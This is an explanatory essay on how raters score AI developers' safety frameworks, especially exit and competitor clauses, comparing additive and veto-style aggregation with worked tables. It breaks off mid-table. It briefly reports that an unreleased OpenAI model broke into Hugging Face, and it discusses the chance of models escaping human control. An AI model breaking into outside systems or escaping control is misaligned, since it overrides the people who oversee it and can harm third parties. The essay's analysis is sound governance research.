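# Scoring AI safety commitments that contain an escape clause: add, multiply or veto?

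## Safety frameworks, exit clauses and how texts are scored

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the contents overlap a good deal. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes four usual parts: how the developer identifies ways its systems could cause a catastrophe, how it tests what a model can do, which safeguards it considers adequate at each level of capability, and how it intends to hold itself to the policy. No universal standard sets how much risk is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself.

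Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. The survey is by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks.

Many of the promises in these texts are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses their common name, if-then commitments. Once a model reaches a capability level that the developer set in advance, called the threshold, the developer is committed to a specified response.

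Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example. If a model could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Anyone who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may be able to undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear. Developers can continue as before with models that lack the capability. The commitment appeals partly because people can support it while disagreeing about how near the danger is. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and those who think it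 is remote give up little beyond the cost of some testing.

Developers' own versions can be much looser. In the text that METR quotes, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold once it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" and "sufficiently minimized" when a case arises.

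### Why outsiders score these texts

A dozen policies are hard to compare by reading them, because each uses its own vocabulary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went through more than 100 pages for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management, and needed over 100,000 words to explain their scores. The scores show a gap that reading alone would not. The median framework reached 18%, while a developer that copied the best provision any rival had already published on each criterion would reach 54%. Developers would find it harder to call those provisions impractical, since competitors have already committed to them.

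Scores may also put pressure on developers. Alaga and colleagues expect companies to improve their frameworks after a bad grade, or to look best in class, provided that the grades are public and the companies' audience regards them as legitimate. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may also encourage developers to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. If firm language earns points and an escape clause loses few, the easiest way for a developer to score well is to write firm commitments and include an escape clause.

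Then there is the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own text. In the European Union a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which it supplies a framework to the EU's AI Office. Regulators who rely on these documents need some way to judge them, and Alaga and colleagues advise them to start practising early. The wording of an exit also matters more once a statute holds a developer to its own words, because a developer that uses an exit written into its framework may not have violated the framework at all. (Stelling and colleagues call it legally unclear what would count as a violation.)

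A rater who scores a text takes it at face value, so none of these scores measures conduct. Companies do not always do what they wrote. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A developer may also have better safeguards than it describes publicly.

### Ways out of a commitment

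An exit clause is any wording that lets the developer avoid a commitment it has made. We can illustrate the forms it takes with the earlier promise about the novice and the weapon, in a case where a model has crossed the threshold but the safeguards are unfinished.

A waiver is a power to set a commitment aside in a particular case without changing the text. The chief executive can use it to approve the release of a model that the commitment would otherwise block, but the commitment still applies to the next model. An amendment power is a power to rewrite the framework itself, so that the commitment changes or disappears. For example, the company could raise the threshold in a new version so that the model no longer crosses it. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones, so the company can cite the rival's release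 to justify its own.

METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting development in only eight. Developers do update their policies, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. Some power to amend is necessary, since nobody could have written a policy in 2023 that would still suit the models of 2026, and Alaga and colleagues expect early frameworks to need significant improvement. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the leading laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues point out that when developers publish no change log and no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest update from a retreat.

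Competitor clauses have recently drawn the sharpest criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The reviewers worry about a race to the bottom, in which each developer uses another's lapse to justify its own.

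For scoring, an exit clause's form matters less than what it requires of the developer that uses it. A waiver might require an outside body's consent. An amendment might take effect only after thirty days' notice and published reasons, or it might keep a minimum safeguard in place. An unrestricted exit is an exit clause that names no trigger, requires no outside approval, notice or published reasons, and keeps no minimum safeguard in place. A competitor clause names a trigger, so by this definition it is not an unrestricted exit, although in a crowded market the trigger may soon be met.

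### From a text to a number

Raters usually score separate features of a commitment, called components, before giving it a single score. Four components are enough here, each scored from 0 to 1.

- **Threshold precision:** how exactly the text fixes the point at which the promise falls due. For questions about restricted biology and chemistry, xAI's framework set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20, which an outsider could in principle check; "severe" risk is much harder to check.
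- **Firmness of wording:** "we will" against "we may consider".
- **Outside verification:** whether anyone other than the developer checks that it did what it promised.
- **Exit restriction:** 0 for an unrestricted exit, and more as the clause asks more of the developer.

Exit clauses are easy to leave out. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to frameworks, has a careful codebook with separate categories for the trigger of a commitment and for the action that a result obliges the developer to take, but none of its nine categories is specifically for exits. A sentence counts as a commitment, roughly, if the developer is its subject and its verb is on a list that runs from "will" and "must" down to "may" and "consider". Read literally, that test would count "we may lower these safeguards" as a commitment. This does no harm in a study that tracks changes of wording, but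 a score based on the number of commitments would reward a developer for adding an exit clause.

Once the components have scores, the rater needs an aggregation rule, the formula that turns them into one score. The most common is the additive rule, the weighted arithmetic mean. With component scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The weights in this formula work as rates of exchange between scores, though they look like statements of importance. *Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides by Caperna, gives the example of a country that scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation, an average of 6.7. If water rises by a point and sanitation falls by a point, to 0.4, the average is still 6.7, because equal weights let a point gained on one score offset a point lost on another.

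An aggregation rule is compensatory if a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The additive rule is fully compensatory. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) describes it as assuming full substitutability, so a surplus on one component can wholly offset a deficit on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a sufficiently low score on one component. Caperna illustrates the case for such a rule with two dishes. One scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste, and the other scores 5 for both. The arithmetic mean ranks the first dish higher, 5.5 to 5.0, even though it is unsafe to eat.

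Published ratings of safety frameworks mostly use averages. Stelling and colleagues take weighted averages over 65 criteria, and the Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades, though each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. In the Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic has the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, with praise for its detailed definitions, thresholds and risk tiers. One reviewer in the same round judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had undermined frameworks "across the board". The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel marked Anthropic down heavily for the retreat and it still came first, or whether the detail made up for it.

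### Three invented commitments

An invented example avoids that difficulty. Three developers have each promised safeguards against the same danger. Commitment A has an exact threshold, firm wording and a good outside check, but it also lets the developer drop the whole commitment at will. Commitment B is moderate throughout. Commitment C puts some restrictions on its exit, and its other terms are nearly as strong as A's. A rater gives them these scores, and the last column is their plain average, with each component weighted 0.25.

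| Commitment | Threshold precision | Firmness of wording | Outside verification | Exit restriction | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

C comes first, and few people would object to that. But A oddly beats B, even though A's author may abandon it on any day, for any reason or none, while B holds moderately well in every respect. A scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 higher than B in the first three columns and 0.6 lower in the fourth, so it finishes 0.2 ahead in total and 0.05 ahead on average.

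Whether that is a mistake depends first on whether an unrestricted exit makes the promise empty. If it does, A's exact threshold and outside check belong to an obligation that lasts only as long as the developer wants, so the 0.8 and the 0.9s measure very little. But a developer with a free exit may still keep its word, say because its staff or customers would notice if it didn't, and then an exact promise is worth more than a vague one even though both are revocable. On that view, A has a serious weakness and some real strengths, and adding them up is reasonable.

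It also depends on whether raters could reliably apply a rule that treats the exit as decisive. They have to decide whether the clause scores 0, 0.1 or 0.4. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators might disagree over ambiguous passages, even with a checklist for every criterion, and Alaga and colleagues list inconsistent scores among the limitations of their own rubric. Under equal-weight addition, a rater who mistakenly scores A's exit at 0.4 raises the total from 0.65 to 0.75. Under a rule that makes the exit decisive, the same mistake could move A from the bottom of the table to the top. A rater might therefore agree that a free exit makes a promise worthless but still add points, to avoid letting one disputed sentence determine the whole score.

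## The exit clauses in AI developers' frameworks

Most published exit clauses have more conditions than the one in Commitment A. Developers keep rewriting these conditions, so a grade holds only for the version the rater read. Anthropic and OpenAI have written the most explicit clauses, both meant for a situation in which a rival builds a dangerous model and protects it badly.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

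According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The only exit that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in that 2023 text, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, was a reference to an "extreme emergency", such as a plainly malicious developer racing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities.

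In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this clause with a much wider one, which it kept until February 2026. Its central promise during that period was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and so endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

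The trigger changed from an imminent catastrophe to a rival's missing safeguards, which is a far more ordinary event. Anthropic had also replaced consulting the government with lobbying it. The clause set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite reversed the earlier arrangement, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the new structure. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. Some promises do not depend on what competitors do. For instance, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

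The promise to delay is now in Appendix A and covers only "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. That delay lasts until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

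Suppose instead that Anthropic and a rival are neck and neck and the rival's safeguards are poor. Neither promise to delay applies. This is the case that the 2024 clause treated as an exception, and in the new text it simply falls outside the commitment. The burden of proof has moved too. Under the old text Anthropic owed the safeguards unless it could point to a careless rival, so if nobody knew much about the rivals, the safeguards stayed. Under Appendix A it owes a delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so if nobody knows much, it owes nothing. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment. (It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, but considering is not a commitment.)

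A rater looking for an escape clause in Appendix A could easily miss it, because it lies in the conditions that must hold before either promise to delay applies. Both promises are worded firmly ("we will delay"), and the only sentence that begins with "however" is in the lesser promise about copying a competitor's better safeguard.

Anthropic's policy deserves credit for one check. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk already posed by others' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must both approve the report that makes the argument. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can approve the report. Where the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its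 competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to press for regulation.

Anthropic can also amend its framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog, so the public may first hear of a changed commitment on the day it changes.

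Anthropic has used this power in both directions. Version 3.2 strengthened the trust, which can now request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Other changes are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and the October 2024 version extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model's weights, from the threats that the next tier of security had to withstand. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was activating that tier. An outsider may question the timing even if persuaded by Anthropic's published reason, which was that the danger at that tier came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and much less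 from theft.

An amendment can change a commitment without changing its wording. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that a model does not count as "highly capable" merely because AI tools have greatly sped up research, if overall progress is holding steady or slowing for other reasons. Both promises to delay in Appendix A depend on that definition, but the changelog lists no change to Appendix A. A rater who compared only the appendix across versions would therefore find no reason to lower the score.

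The definition may already matter in practice. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This evidence is thin, but it makes it unwise to grade Appendix A as if its scenarios were remote.

### OpenAI's clause and its three conditions

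OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, in its *Preparedness Framework v2*, under the heading of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival's system has reached OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of capability there without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

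On paper this is much tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, mainly because of the last condition. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff and others whom the leadership appoints for one-year terms, only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody has to ask it beforehand.

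OpenAI could also reach the same result less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the public evidence about how those companies protect them. None of the three conditions applies at that stage. On a plain reading, a careless rival could therefore lower the standard for "sufficient" without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause or announcing anything. A rater who gave full credit for the three conditions would be crediting a restriction that OpenAI may not need to meet.

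OpenAI's power to amend its framework is looser than Anthropic's. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then makes the final decision through the usual process. In the passage on updates, OpenAI does not promise to give notice of changes or publish its reasons.

The April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was replacing the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the framework's Critical level and linked to the April 2025 version, which said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier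 AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public. Announcing a procedure in a blog post does not repeal the marginal-risk clause, but a grade of the April 2025 text will lapse once OpenAI replaces that text.

### Comparisons hidden in the threshold

Williams and colleagues reviewed the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI's framework was also reviewed but is not one of the six. The wording below comes from the 2025 versions. METR found that every framework it surveyed provides for updates, so readers may want to check for newer versions.

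Google DeepMind had the frankest exit clause. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a smaller exit for its security against model theft. It calls its security levels recommendations and says it may adjust them if its understanding of the risks changes, for instance because a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Here the wording that allows amendments is almost the same as a competitor clause. Google DeepMind may also adjust the levels if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

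Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model would also enable the scenario, Meta's model does not reach that level, so the safeguards for it are not required and Meta needs no exit clause. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, but its framework leaves unclear whether those tools include rival models.

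Raters score exit clauses and thresholds in separate columns, so a developer's score can depend on where it puts a comparison with rivals. If Meta had written a fixed threshold and added "we may disregard it if a comparable model is already available", it would have lost points for the exit clause. Because Meta put the same comparison inside its definition of "critical", a rater may instead give it points for a demanding definition. The coding rules therefore need to put any comparison with rivals in the exit column, wherever it appears in the text.

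### Why a competitor clause is hard to apply correctly

These clauses have a plausible rationale. If terrorists can already get what they need from a rival's model, spending heavily to refuse them protects nobody. Williams and colleagues grant that it seems reasonable to ask why a company should pay for safeguards that leave the world no safer. They also point out that the argument would sound odd in other industries. An airline, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator that it may cut back on safety because a competitor has killed more passengers.

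Their main objection is practical. To use the clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as the developer fears, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

Developers can find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have only marketing or test results that use different methods. Safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them confidential, others do not show in a model's behaviour, and there is no settled way to measure how well any of them work. If a developer overrates a rival's capabilities or underrates its safeguards, the mistake gives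 the developer grounds to relax its own commitments, which also saves it money. For example, if a developer had an 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, and its errors were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time (0.8³).

Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions for it to stay the same. Attackers must know about the rival's unprotected model. They must be able to switch to it easily, which is doubtful if it requires their own hardware and they already use your model. Two weakly protected models together must be no more useful to them than one. The third condition is the least plausible, because models have different strengths and a patient attacker can combine them.

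Harms that nobody intends are a clearer case, because they grow with the number of people exposed. A second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, however bad the first one was. If models can escape human control, the chances add up in much the same way. With n models that each carry an independent probability p of such an event, the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

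For p = 1%, the formula gives just under 2% for two models and 4.9% for five. It understates the risk if the models make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

A clause can do damage even when every developer applies it accurately. Suppose "meaningful" means a 5% increase in total risk, and six developers in turn each relax their safeguards enough to add 4%. Each has kept within its own rule, but the total has gone up by about a quarter. Williams and colleagues also describe a quicker decline, in which a single careless developer triggers everyone else's clause at once. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the rival's slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI only has to beat the level set by the most careless company.

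### Six questions to ask of an exit

These texts suggest five restrictions a rater should look for, each of which guards against a different kind of abuse. A named trigger stops the developer from leaving merely because the commitment has become inconvenient. Outside approval lets somebody without a stake in the release refuse. Notice gives employees, customers and officials time to object while an objection could still matter. A published reason lets outsiders judge afterwards whether the exit was honest. A surviving minimum limits how much safety is lost if the other restrictions fail. The sixth question is who decides. A rater should record the answer but give no points for it, because even an unrestricted exit has somebody who decides to use it.

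Each of the other five can score 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Restriction | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | None | Named, but only the developer can judge whether it has occurred | Named, and an outsider can check it |
| Outside approval | Management or the board decides | A body inside the company but independent of management must consent | A regulator or other outside body must consent |
| Notice or delay | The exit can take effect at once | Advance notice of no fixed length | A fixed period before it takes effect |
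| Published reason | None, or only a record of what changed | An explanation of part of the decision | A full explanation |
| Surviving minimum | None | A minimum that depends on what rivals do | A fixed minimum |

The exit restriction score from the previous section is then the average of the five:

e = (trigger + approval + notice + reason + minimum) / 5.

An unrestricted exit scores 0 on every row and so 0 overall, as it should. But the average is an additive rule, so high scores on some rows can offset a 0 on another. A clause with a checkable trigger and a full explanation would score 0.4 even if none of the safeguard remained afterwards. A rater who thinks the surviving minimum matters most can give it more weight, but should set the weight before reading any company's text.

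OpenAI's competitor clause scores 1.5 out of 5, or 0.3. It names a trigger, but words like "comparable" safeguards leave OpenAI to judge whether the trigger has occurred, so the trigger gets 0.5. Outside approval gets 0 because the chief executive decides. Notice also gets 0 because OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment but can do so the same day. The score for the published reason is debatable, but 0.5 seems fair. OpenAI has to say that it is adjusting and support the claim that it remains more protective than the rival, but it doesn't have to publish its case that overall risk will not rise. The minimum gets 0.5 because it depends on the rival.

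Anthropic's power to amend its policy has no trigger, since the company may propose a change for any reason. The board approves the change, and the trust must be consulted but need not consent, so outside approval gets 0. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so no advance notice is required. It promises to record the differences in a changelog but not to give its reasons, though in practice it nearly always does. Any part of the policy can be amended, including the commitment to maintain current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

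| | OpenAI's competitor clause | Anthropic's amendment power |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides (no points) | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Named trigger | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outside approval | 0 | 0 |
| Notice or delay | 0 | 0 |
| Published reason | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surviving minimum | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exit restriction | 0.3 | 0 |

By this scoring, Anthropic's amendment power is an unrestricted exit. That is arguably harsh, because a board vote and a public changelog are real obstacles, and many companies have weaker ones. A more generous rater might give the changelog 0.5 for published reasons, which would bring the total to 0.1. Even that small total would mean the clause no longer counted as unrestricted.

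It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that OpenAI's framework is the harder one to leave. OpenAI has an amendment power too, and on these criteria it also scores 0. If the three conditions of the competitor clause ever became a nuisance, OpenAI could delete them first and then relax its safeguards. A developer with several exits can choose the easiest, which suggests grading a framework by its least restricted exit:

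E = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ).

But nearly every framework would then score close to 0, because nearly every developer can amend its framework. The formula also doesn't distinguish between rewriting a commitment for every later model and setting it aside for one release. A rater can show that difference by scoring the amendment power separately from the other exits and publishing both scores.

### What the law adds

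The framework enforceable under California's SB 53 may not be the one that raters score. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the framework required under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks. Anthropic likewise writes that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

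The split partly benefits the public, because OpenAI's legal document makes no exception for careless competitors. In it, OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A release that passed under the marginal-risk clause would also have to meet this standard. However, OpenAI sets the standard itself and describes its judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold as holistic.

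The legal document also has a stricter procedure for amendments. OpenAI's legal department oversees them, and the company presents material changes to a safety committee of the board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish what it changed and why. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy the California act and the EU code, so the 30-day deadline is presumably based on its understanding of what the law requires. On the checklist, the procedure earns a full point for the published reason and no other points, because the directors oversee changes but the text does not require their consent. It scores 0.2, compared with 0 for the amendment power in the Preparedness Framework.

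The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it could in principle raise a threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. Publishing the reasons afterwards is better than never publishing them, since investors, journalists and regulators will eventually read them, but nobody gets the chance to object before the release. OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months and, for the EU code, to drawing up a plan to fix any failure to adhere to it.

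European law may also restrict the competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues consider the AI Act unclear on whether a company may measure its risk against a competitor's. The Code of Practice appears to allow this for security, but only if the comparison is with openly available models. The position is less clear for safeguards against harmful use or behaviour. A clause as broad as OpenAI's could therefore be lawful for one kind of safeguard but not another.

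GovAI sees the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and the AI Act, so their wording matters beyond the firms that wrote them. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request that OpenAI published in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to strengthen cybersecurity protections. Neither change would restrict a developer's power to rewrite its framework.

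Ordinary liability law could restrict the use of exit clauses more than any of these statutes. A company that recognises a danger and installs safeguards, then removes them because a rival has none, will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this situation to that of a worker who spent time in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. A developer that invoked a competitor clause would be making the same argument as the mine owners, and would have put it in writing before any harm occurred.

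## The case for adding up points

A rater who has scored an exit clause must still combine that score with the scores for the rest of the commitment. Most published ratings of AI developers use some form of the additive rule, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the score for component i and wᵢ is its weight.

### What addition gets right

Under the additive rule, every improvement earns credit. If a developer raises component i by Δ, its total rises by wᵢΔ, however badly it does elsewhere. Suppose the developer that made Commitment A, the strong promise with a free exit, hires a better outside auditor, which raises its verification score from 0.8 to 1. With equal weights, its total goes up by 0.05. Under a rule that let the free exit reduce the whole score to zero, the developer would earn nothing for the auditor and would have one less reason to hire one.

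The sum is also easy to check. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four parts of their assessment. These average 34.25%, and they published an overall score of 34%. A reader who thinks one part deserves more weight can change the weight and see how the score changes.

Adding also limits the effect of rating mistakes. If a rater misjudges component i by δ, the total is off by only wᵢδ, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. With n equally weighted components, each with an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error in the total is σ/√n. For 65 components and a typical error of 20 percentage points, that is about 2.5 points. This requires independent errors, because a rater who scores every component 20 points too high will also make the total 20 points too high.

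Finally, a promise can be informative even if the developer is free to drop it. Employees learn which test result should stop a release, and regulators learn when to start asking questions. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on risk gives outsiders a reference point, so they can see when a company relaxes its standards. A developer that sets an exact threshold and then ignores it at least owes people an explanation. But a developer that has promised only to deal with "severe" risks can decide that a particular risk isn't severe, and it may never need its exit clause. A rater who looked only at exit clauses would miss the escape that vague wording allows.

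How much an escape clause matters also depends on what the framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company develop its own risk management and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and they think current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose. Freedom to revise the text arguably helps with that purpose, because nobody yet knows which practices work. If a score is meant to measure how thoroughly a company has worked out its procedures, it makes sense to add up points for them, even if the company could abandon them all at any time.

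### How SaferAI adds up 65 criteria

The SaferAI study is the most detailed example of the additive rule applied to safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from established risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so the standard is deliberately higher than current practice. They divided the 65 criteria among four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

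- **Risk identification:** how the company finds and models possible dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which thresholds and safeguards follow from that.
- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are, and how the company checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who advises and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist, and each framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the matter, 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends partly because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish frameworks that never mention a matter from those that mention it in passing.

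Discretionary wording lowers the score. In February 2025 xAI wrote in its framework that it "would" do various things, and in August it changed "would" to "may" for many of them. It lost marks for outside testing, emergency procedures and sharing information with other bodies.

A criterion's share of the final score is its weight multiplied by the weights of the levels above it. The criterion on pausing development makes up 20% of its group, the group makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total, so the criterion counts for 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the final score. The two heaviest criteria, at 5% each, are whether the framework covers the main known risks and whether it justifies leaving any out.

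In a few places the study takes a maximum instead of an average, because a company can reach the same goal by different routes. One example is the protection of a model against theft. Let a be the score for describing the security measures precisely, b the score for showing that they are sufficient, and c the score for having outsiders verify them. The combined score is

max(0.6a + 0.4b, c).

Anthropic scored 50% on a, 25% on b and 25% on c. Its combined score was 40%, the weighted average of a and b, because that was higher than its score on c. A company with excellent outside verification and almost no published detail could still score 90%. This is even more forgiving than an average, since a low score on one route doesn't lower the total if the other route is good. That seems reasonable for alternative ways to secure a model, but it would not be for exit clauses, because stating a threshold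 exactly doesn't make up for not being bound by it.

One researcher made the initial judgments for the first three dimensions and another for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and the Emirati company G42 third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, according to a disclosure in the study. No company exceeded 50% on any dimension. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

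Meta came fourth with 21%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. This is surprising, because another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other raters also consider evidence such as safety research and the reports companies publish about their models. In its framework, Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and gives more detail about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases, such as saying that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

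Meta's published dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%, close enough that one criterion could have reversed their order. On the criterion for pausing development, Meta scored 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. If Google DeepMind had also scored 50%, its average would have risen by 1.3 points, putting it ahead. Adding up points limits how far one misjudged item can move a total, but even a small change can alter the ranking when scores are close.

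### What an exit clause costs in the SaferAI study

None of the 65 criteria covers how a developer may waive or amend its framework, so an amendment power as such has zero weight. Some criteria relate to exits, though, and multiplying out the weights gives their share of the total.

| Criterion | Share of total | Connection with exits |
|---|---|---|
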